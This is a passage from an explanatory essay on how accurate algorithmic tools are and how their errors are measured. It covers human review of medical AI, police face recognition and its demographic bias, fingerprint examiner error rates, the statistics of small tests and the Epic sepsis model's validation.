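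In practice, o would probably fall too, because people who trust a model override it less often. A reviewer who ends up approving everything does no harm, but leaves the final error rate the same as the model's.

The experiments on luggage and mammograms varied how often the target appeared, not how often an AI was wrong, so applying the effect to AI review is an inference. If the effect does apply, many studies of AI review overestimate how well people check. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer to examine how radiologists respond to high prevalence and to AI, whereas fewer than one mammogram in 100 shows cancer in ordinary screening.

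### How accurate an AI must be for novice nurses

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to calculate how accurate an AI has to be when the person checking it is inexperienced. The main version of the model is

error rate = R × (1 − A),

where A is the AI's accuracy and R is the share of its outputs that the nurse follows. This is the first half of the review formula, with R in place of 1 − c. It assumes that a nurse who departs from the AI's advice is always right.

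R, the share of the AI's outputs that the nurse follows, rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice on a complex task, the AI must be about 89.4% accurate to keep the error rate below 10%. At that accuracy, the novice follows about 94% of its outputs, so the error rate is 94% of 10.6%, or just under 10%. For an experienced nurse on a simple task, 81% accuracy is enough to meet the same limit.

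If nobody checked the AI, it would need to be 90% accurate to meet the same target. The novice's review lowers this requirement by less than one percentage point, so the 89% figure mostly reflects the assumption that novices hardly check anything.

That assumption rests on little evidence about nurses. Tajima estimated the effect of accuracy from experiments in which 3,502 members of the public used a model to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. In one experiment, people agreed with the model about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% when told it was 95% accurate. Some of them would have reached the same answer without the model, so agreement overstates how much they relied on it. Tajima chose the effects of experience and difficulty based on theory, and describes the resulting thresholds as illustrations, not standards for nursing.

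In a second version of the model, nurses also make mistakes of their own. If a novice working alone would be right 60% of the time, the AI's required accuracy rises from 89% to 92%. Nurses' ability to catch the AI's errors has a much larger effect. To keep a novice's error rate below 20% on complex tasks, the AI must be 78% accurate in the main version, but only 52% accurate if they follow wrong outputs half as often.

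Under the model's assumptions, a better AI would not make nurses so careless that errors increased. People in the speed-dating experiments relied only slightly more on accurate models than on less accurate ones, so the predicted error rate falls steadily as the AI improves.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer who can catch errors today may be worse at it after a year of working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who, according to The Hospitalist, had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

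If a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, it would drop from 40% to 32%. In the earlier example, that would raise the final error rate from 5.85% to 6.25%. But the Polish study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors began to use the AI for those most likely to have an adenoma.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such decline. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors in Norway performed before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

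| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant before-to-after change in either group. This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI helped doctors find more adenomas of that size. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. A hospital can't assume that its doctors will keep or lose their skills, but it can have them do some examinations without AI and track the results.

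### Better ways to organise the review

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still argue that hospitals should organise the review better, for example by sending people only the cases in which the model is least certain. Suppose the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 cases it is least certain about. The reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 40% of errors and overrides 3% of correct outputs, now sees only those 1,000. They correct 120 errors and introduce 21, so 401 of the 10,000 final decisions are wrong, or about 4%, compared with 5.85% when the same person reviewed every case.

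This works because nearly a third of the outputs the reviewer sees are wrong, and errors may be easier to notice when they are less rare. But nobody checks the other 200 errors, where the model was confident. Tajima recommends this kind of selection but hasn't tested it. The best evidence comes from the MASAI trial, where the AI chose which mammograms got a second reader and the rate of interval cancers was no worse. Every mammogram still had at least one reader, so the trial doesn't show that a hospital can safely leave the confident outputs unchecked.

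Software could also display a confidence level for each case and let the doctor decide how carefully to check. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the design of a randomised trial of a similar idea, showing the AI's usual accuracy alongside a colour-coded signal for each case.

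Another reply is that doctors should reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. The eye-tracking study gives some reason to expect this to help, since readers working without the AI found 71% of the cancers it had missed. A doctor who had already written down "cancer" would at least have to decide to change the answer. But judging first could also make doctors reject good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors in their trial may have clung to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions from GPT-4. Judging first could therefore raise both c and o, and it also loses much of the time that AI saves. Sánchez favours this approach but presents it as a proposal that still needs testing.

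Hospitals could also measure c and o directly by adding old cases that the AI got wrong to reviewers' normal work, with safeguards so that no real patient is affected. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In hospitals, the added cases would show whether reviewers are still checking, and might weaken the prevalence effect by making errors seem less rare.

### Second tests and appeals

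A second test can catch errors that a second look at the same image cannot. In the example at the start, 585 people tested positive but only 90 of them were ill. Suppose all 585 take a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first test's. Then 81 of the ill people and about 25 of the healthy ones test positive again, so the share of positive results that are right rises from 15% to about 77%. But nine more ill people get a false all-clear.

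Breast screening already accepts some errors that later tests can catch. Among the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial, doctors called back 2.2% of those in the AI group for further tests, and about two in three of those called back did not have cancer. The further tests corrected these false alarms, but the women had a worrying wait first.

A second test can't help people whom the model wrongly clears, because nobody orders one for them. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could dismiss a false alert at the bedside, but when the model missed a case, they had no alert to check.

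A COMPAS score predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can check that the facts behind the score are correct, but can't check the prediction before deciding, because the outcome isn't known yet. With face recognition, investigators can look for other evidence that the match is right, though some police officers treat the match itself as proof.

The right to appeal works only if people know that something has gone wrong and have the means to object. A patient whom a model wrongly clears has no reason to complain until the illness gets worse. Someone who is refused treatment knows about the refusal but may still not appeal. The US health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 people appealed only 11.7% of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve care in advance, although 82% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. Appeals therefore fully or partly reversed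 fewer than one refusal in ten. Many of the unchallenged refusals were probably wrong too, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. These figures cover refusals by people as well as by software.

A defendant in jail has a strong reason to appeal and usually has a lawyer to help. An appeal can correct a false record of a missed court date. It is much less useful when a score is based on accurate facts but is wrong about the defendant, because nobody can prove what a person in jail would have done if released.

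## Face recognition and fingerprint matching, which are used despite known errors

People who defend imperfect models often point out that police already rely on face recognition and fingerprint matching, though both sometimes identify the wrong person. They argue that a society that tolerates those errors has no good reason to demand near-perfection from a diagnostic model or a risk score. The strength of this argument depends on how often the two methods fail and what happens to the people affected.

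### How a face search works

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, face recognition software finds the face in an image and turns its features into a numerical template. It then compares that template with others and scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Police disregard pairs that score below a cut-off. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two images show the same person, and scores from different companies' software are not comparable.

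Phones and passport gates use face recognition to make a one-to-one comparison, but police mostly compare one face with many. In live recognition, cameras scan people in the street and software checks each face against a watchlist, mainly of people the police or courts want to find. In a retrospective search, police compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with stored photographs of people they have arrested. The software returns a list of the most similar faces for an officer to examine.

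The more photographs a system searches, the more likely it is to return a false match. Suppose each comparison of two different people has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Comparing a face with a single passport photograph will almost never produce one. Searching a 10,000-person watchlist will produce one about 1% of the time, and searching 19 million photographs, roughly the number in the UK's Police National Database, will produce 19 on average. A search of a large database therefore needs a much higher cut-off for declaring a match than unlocking a phone does.

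NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the best-known tests. For one-to-one comparisons, it takes pairs of photographs of the same person and measures the share that score below the cut-off. For searches, it counts how often the software fails to return a person who is in the database. In its 2018 tests, the best algorithms failed in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2025, the Japanese company NEC reported that its newest algorithm had failed in 0.07% of searches in NIST's test on a database of 12 million people.

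Those figures come from good photographs. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, noted in 2020 that one leading algorithm's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on high-quality mugshots to 9.3% on pictures taken in uncontrolled settings. POST says live recognition's error rate increases by 9.3% outside a testing environment, but Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* points out that the figure comes from a set of NIST results.

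False match rates also vary between demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* that, in one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

### How the denominator changes the error rate

London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025. The cameras raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The force's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, calculated as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is 0.48%.

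Both figures are right. The first is relevant to someone walking past the camera, whose chance of causing a false alert is about 1 in 315,000. An officer who receives an alert needs the second, which is the chance that the system has flagged the wrong person, about 1 in 208. This second figure is one minus the positive predictive value, so it depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list.

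The table also includes the final results of a trial in Western Australia, from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, and earlier results from Essex, from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
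| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

An alert in Western Australia was more than six times as likely to be wrong as one in London. Part of the gap comes from the software's mistakes, as it produced about twice as many false alerts per face in Western Australia. The rest arises because true alerts were about a third as common there, at one for every 4,900 faces compared with one for every 1,500 in London. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported slightly worse interim figures from the Western Australian trial, with 8 of 209 alerts wrong.

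Very small changes in the rate per face therefore matter a great deal. In the worst laboratory result reported in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the software that London uses gave one false alert per 6,000 people, with a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 525 false alerts instead of 10, and one alert in five would have been wrong. The Home Office says performance on the street has been far better than this, and the London figures support that.

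Some critics would measure errors as a share of the people arrested. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who says that nobody will know the error rate until the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it will be 50% if half of them are not convicted. This measure counts every failure to convict as a recognition error. But a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, because the camera only has to establish who the person is, not whether they committed the crime.

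Rowlings is right, though, that a correct alert is not necessarily useful. London's 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests. Some of the others involved people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers wanted to check but had no reason to arrest.

These rates exclude wanted people whom the cameras missed, because nobody learns that they were there. The Home Office says that the system has an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist. If that held on London's streets, the 2,067 true alerts would imply that about 255 people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. Counting them would raise the number of errors from 10 to 265. Most of the extra errors would do no harm to the people missed, but a violent offender who was missed could go on to harm someone else.

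### Eight false alerts out of ten

Eight of the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged were black. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called it disturbing.

Whether the force is right depends on who walked past the cameras. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, and if they made up the same share of the people scanned, eight or more of ten false alerts would almost never involve black people by chance. But the force often uses the cameras in places with larger black populations, such as Croydon and Lewisham. If 40% of the people scanned were black, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 1.2%. If half were black, it would be about 5.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold for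 statistical significance. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnic group.

Even if the imbalance isn't significant, ten errors are too few to show that the software treats everyone equally. The laboratory test the police rely on has the same problem. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the live software in 2023. At cut-offs of 0.58 and below, significantly more black people than white or Asian people had false matches. Between 0.60 and 0.62 the test produced only eight false matches and no significant difference between groups, and at 0.64 it produced no false matches. The researcher Pete Fussey objected that there was too little data to support the claim that the software was free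 of bias.

The Metropolitan Police usually sets its cut-off for a match at 0.64, where false matches are rare. As long as the force doesn't lower the cut-off, that rarity protects people better than a finding of equality between groups based on eight errors. Essex Police used a cut-off of 0.55 with another company's software. After two studies of possible bias reached different conclusions, it paused its cameras to work on the software and its own procedures.

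### The Police National Database

The evidence of unequal errors is much stronger for retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm that UK police use to search the Police National Database. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 police photographs. They ran 3,513 searches for people in this test database and 3,914 for people not in it.

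With no cut-off, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a cut-off always returns somebody, even if the suspect is not in the database. The next table shows the results at different cut-offs. The last six columns give the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database.

| Cut-off | Found when present | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
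|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women, 0.1%, represents roughly one search. Lower cut-offs are worse for black women even though the ratio falls to 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, because the gap between the two groups' false-match rates grows from about 10 percentage points to 57.

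Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 would reduce false matches for black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, and the software would still find 97.4% of the people who were there. A cut-off of 0.90 would remove false matches for everyone, but the software would then miss 17% of black men compared with only 1% of Asian men.

A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database but who is not the suspect in the search picture. The NPL worked out who these people would be if search pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as arrests in 2020–22. White men made up about 69% of those arrests, Asian men 7% and black women 1%. At a cut-off of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of the top-ranked false matches, Asian men 27% and black women 9%.

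The test probably understates how often police get false matches, because the real database is about 100 times as large and each search has many more chances to produce one. But blurred CCTV pictures tend to get lower similarity scores, which reduces false matches and also makes the software miss more of the right people.

### The dispute over raising the cut-off

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also lowered the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council soon reversed the decision.

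UK police now make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year. If the same percentages applied to 300,000 searches, the lower cut-off would produce possible matches in 168,000 and the higher one in 42,000. The case for keeping the other 126,000 depends on how many included the actual suspect. If only 6,000 did, the higher cut-off would lose those leads but spare officers 120,000 results that showed only innocent people. If 60,000 did, the police had a serious complaint about losing so many real leads.

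Nobody seems to have published that number. Without it, the police could not weigh a lost lead against an innocent person's name on a list, as a threshold probability requires. The NPL's results can't supply it either, because a higher cut-off lost few real matches in its test, whereas real searches often start from poor pictures. In Scotland, where police counted positive matches instead of possible ones, only about 2% of 4,006 searches produced one, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. That figure covers two different databases, so it only weakly suggests that most possible matches don't turn out to be positive ones.

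The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off is now in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's test says that, at the police's setting, the algorithm finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the test, the algorithm reached that rate only at cut-offs of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office says these differences arise in "a limited set of circumstances".

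The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned about the bias only around the time the results came out. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular meetings. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can be set so that there is no significant difference between groups.

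### Two wrongful arrests

The police defended the lower cut-off mainly by saying that trained people check every match. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes two cases in which this checking failed.

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had never been there and had been working at the time. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers questioned him and showed him a picture of the suspect. When he asked whether the man looked anything like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance. His photograph was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture.

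Thames Valley Police later wrote that bias in the software may have led to the arrest. The force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the pictures themselves. If they did, they accepted a match that other officers found laughable when they saw the man in person.

In the second case, South Wales Police arrested a black man over stalking offences after he came 32nd in a list of possible matches. At most one person on such a list can be the suspect, so at least 31 of the first 32 must be innocent, unless the same person appears more than once. In the NPL's test, every correct match came first or second. A blurred picture could push the right person further down, but such a low ranking gives little reason to suspect anyone. The force apologised and paid damages in November 2025.

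Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Police chiefs' documents from the same month recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But the police don't always tell people that a face search led to their arrest, and Choudhury found out only because he complained.

### What the inspectors found

After the NPL's results, the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches. Inspectors visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and reported in November. Their press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the searches a valuable tool when officers use them properly, but warns that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must confirm a match through further enquiries.

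LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* cites a watchdog report that found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took "inappropriate investigative action". Many forces also failed to check their own use of the system properly. Twelve forces had audited at least as many searches as required, but seven had not appointed an auditor, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none.

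A Home Office survey published with the report suggests that the misunderstanding is common. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, about a third of officers either wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the true shares may differ.

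The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, and police forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. The second finding matters at least as much, because the case for tolerating the errors rests on the crimes the searches help solve. Some searches have helped, and the Home Office cites one that identified a man who then admitted burgling 79 properties. But the police cannot say how often searches help in this way, or how many of the suspects they would have found anyway.

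### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

Fingerprint matching is much older than face recognition, but for most of its history nobody measured its error rate properly. Software searches a database for prints similar to a mark from the crime scene. A human examiner then compares the mark with each candidate and either decides whether the two came from the same finger or calls the comparison inconclusive.

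In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. Five examiners made all six false matches, while 85% of examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent check by a second examiner would have caught all six.

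Later studies found broadly similar results. In Eldridge, De Donno and Champod (2021), examiners comparing palm prints declared a false match in 0.7% of cases and wrongly excluded the right person in 9.5%. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) used prints that a database search had picked out as similar, which should make the task harder. Examiners still declared a false match in only 0.2% of cases, most of them by one examiner, and wrongly excluded the right person in 4.2%.

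In studies, fingerprint examiners miss many more guilty people than they wrongly identify innocent ones, which is the balance Blackstone wanted. But the examiners knew they were being tested, and may have been more careful than usual.

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed this evidence in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council held that the false positive rate of a method for matching evidence to a suspect should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps far below, depending on how the method is used. It accepted fingerprint analysis as valid but warned that errors were probably more common than many jurors expect.

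The council left out inconclusive answers, which make an examiner's error rate look lower when counted. On this basis, the 2011 study had six false matches in 3,628 decisions, or 1 in 604, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 306. A study by the Miami-Dade police had 42 in 995, or about 1 in 24, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 18, which is above the 5% ceiling. Most of the Miami errors may have been clerical, such as writing down the wrong finger, but such errors could still harm a defendant.

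A match can be too weak to support a conviction by itself, even when the method's false positive rate is within the ceiling. If police compare a mark from a crime scene with the prints of 20 suspects, one of whom left it, an examiner with a false positive rate of 5% would wrongly match about one of the 19 innocent suspects on average. With a rate of 1 in 604, the average would be about 0.03.

At a cut-off of 0.80, the Police National Database algorithm had an average false positive rate of 2.7%, which is below PCAST's 5% ceiling, but the rate for black women was nearly twice the ceiling. PCAST meant the ceiling for evidence in court, and UK police may use a face match only as a lead. A higher error rate is acceptable for a lead than for evidence, provided that officers don't treat the lead as evidence.

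### Whether the comparison supports diagnostic models and risk scores

Fingerprint matching and live face recognition are good counterexamples to the claim that a method must be almost perfect before anyone may use it. Few people would ban fingerprint evidence because examiners miss one true match in 13. But both methods identify people, and other evidence can often quickly show whether an identification is correct.

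In London, the cameras wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Western Australia's police commissioner said that each of the nine false alerts there ended in a conversation, and he compared an alert to a member of the public pointing out a suspect. The comparison fairly describes how such a system ought to work, since nobody expects members of the public to be right 99% of the time, and an officer can ask for identification before doing anything more intrusive.

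A judge cannot check a COMPAS score in this way because the outcome it predicts has not happened yet. A second fingerprint examiner can disagree with the first, but running COMPAS again on the same facts would produce the same score.

The cameras' errors also do less harm than errors by COMPAS would. London's cameras contributed to 962 arrests and six brief stops of the wrong person, or about 160 arrests for each mistaken stop. Jailing everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score would prevent fewer than two rearrests for each person jailed needlessly. That person could lose months, compared with about five minutes for a person stopped by mistake. So someone can accept the cameras' errors and reject those of COMPAS without contradiction.

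Diagnosis is more like face recognition than fingerprint matching because a separate check can reveal a false alarm, such as a biopsy after a mammogram or a passport check after a camera match. These checks don't help when the system wrongly clears someone.

The police put Choudhury in a cell without first making quick checks that could have protected him, such as asking where he was at the time of the burglary or comparing the two pictures. Shaun Thompson, whom a live face recognition camera wrongly flagged in London in 2024, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Fingerprint errors can take longer to correct. In 2004 the FBI held Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, for two weeks because its examiners had wrongly matched his print to one from the Madrid train bombings. A database search had ranked his print fourth on a list of similar prints, and other examiners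 had confirmed the match knowing what the first examiner had concluded.

Police use of a method also doesn't show that its errors are justified. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court found the force's policy compatible with human rights law, but a lawful policy can still do more harm than good. US courts had admitted bite-mark evidence for about 40 years when PCAST concluded that it was far from scientifically valid. A hospital or court that cites face recognition as a precedent would need to show that the benefits of the police's searches justify their errors. The published figures for live cameras in London give some support for that, but they don't settle whether scanning three million people is an acceptable intrusion on privacy. The police have not yet collected the data needed to judge retrospective searches.

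## Whether a tested error rate holds for the next case

A hospital that compares a tool's 10 missed emergencies with a nurse's 16 assumes the tool will keep missing about 10 in every 100. A court that weighs needless jailings against prevented rearrests makes the same assumption about its risk score. A test only measures how often a model was wrong about past patients or defendants. It may have included too few people to reveal a rare error, and the next person may go to a different hospital or have a mistake in their record.

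### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model makes no errors in n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about

3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher error rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming that none of their patients had died or had complications. It works well for more than about 30 cases. After 50 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

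Showing that a model is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 test cases without an error, and showing that it is wrong less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If the model makes one error in testing, showing the rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases.

Only cases in which the error could happen count towards these totals. To show that a test misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000, researchers need 3,000 people with cancer, which means screening 300,000 people if 1% of them have it. The Swedish physicians who would let an AI miss five emergencies in 100 could accept a tool that missed none in 60. But a tool that misses 2% of emergencies, well within their limit, would have only a 30% chance of missing none in 60, so a fair test would have to be larger and allow a few misses. No test could be large enough to show that a tool meets the public's limit of zero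 misses.

Many tests are far smaller than this. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports that an AI recognised 62 of 64 abnormal chest X-rays. The AI missed 3% of them, but with so few images its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 images come from 300 patients, ten from each, and the model tends to get all ten images of a patient right or all ten wrong, the test provides little more information than 300 independent cases would. The upper limit on the error rate is then closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

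Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic for making decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions when people use them in later calculations. Suppose nobody dies among 30 patients who have a new operation, and the usual operation kills 5%. The upper limit for the new operation is 10%, so a surgeon who treated the limit as an estimate would reject it, although the result is mild evidence in its favour. The paper recommends combining the result with what doctors already know, for example about similar operations. That is sensible for a surgeon choosing between two operations, but riskier when the prior knowledge comes from a company that wants to sell its model. A regulator may then prefer the cruder rule.

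### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

The error rate from a large test can still mislead if the next patients differ from those in the test, or if the developer counted errors in an unhelpful way. The best-known example is the sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when researchers checked it independently.

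Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Yet among 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

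In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having it. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

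The model's performance also varied from place to place and over time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, because many of the patients had COVID-19, a kind of patient the hospitals had not seen a few months earlier.

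In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital group can train on its own patients. It uses a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems. In each system, they looked for the cut-off that would find 60% of sepsis cases.

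| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off that finds 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, and this time the results were in line with the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But one hospital can't copy another's cut-off. At Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would find fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, where staff would have to lower the cut-off to 14 to reach 60%.

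The 60% also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless blood count results are available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before a reliable score was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model found about 42% of the cases there.

The measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared one set of scores from the new version with three official definitions and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test. Ordering that test is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

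By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, think similar weaknesses affect most medical models. Developers often trust a single expert's diagnosis as the truth, and report accuracy without a margin of error. Many test a model only on patients held back from the same dataset they used to build it. Cabitza and colleagues say such results are best read as upper limits on how well the model will do elsewhere. They also criticise developers for treating accuracy as a fixed property of a model, when diseases, equipment and medical practice change.

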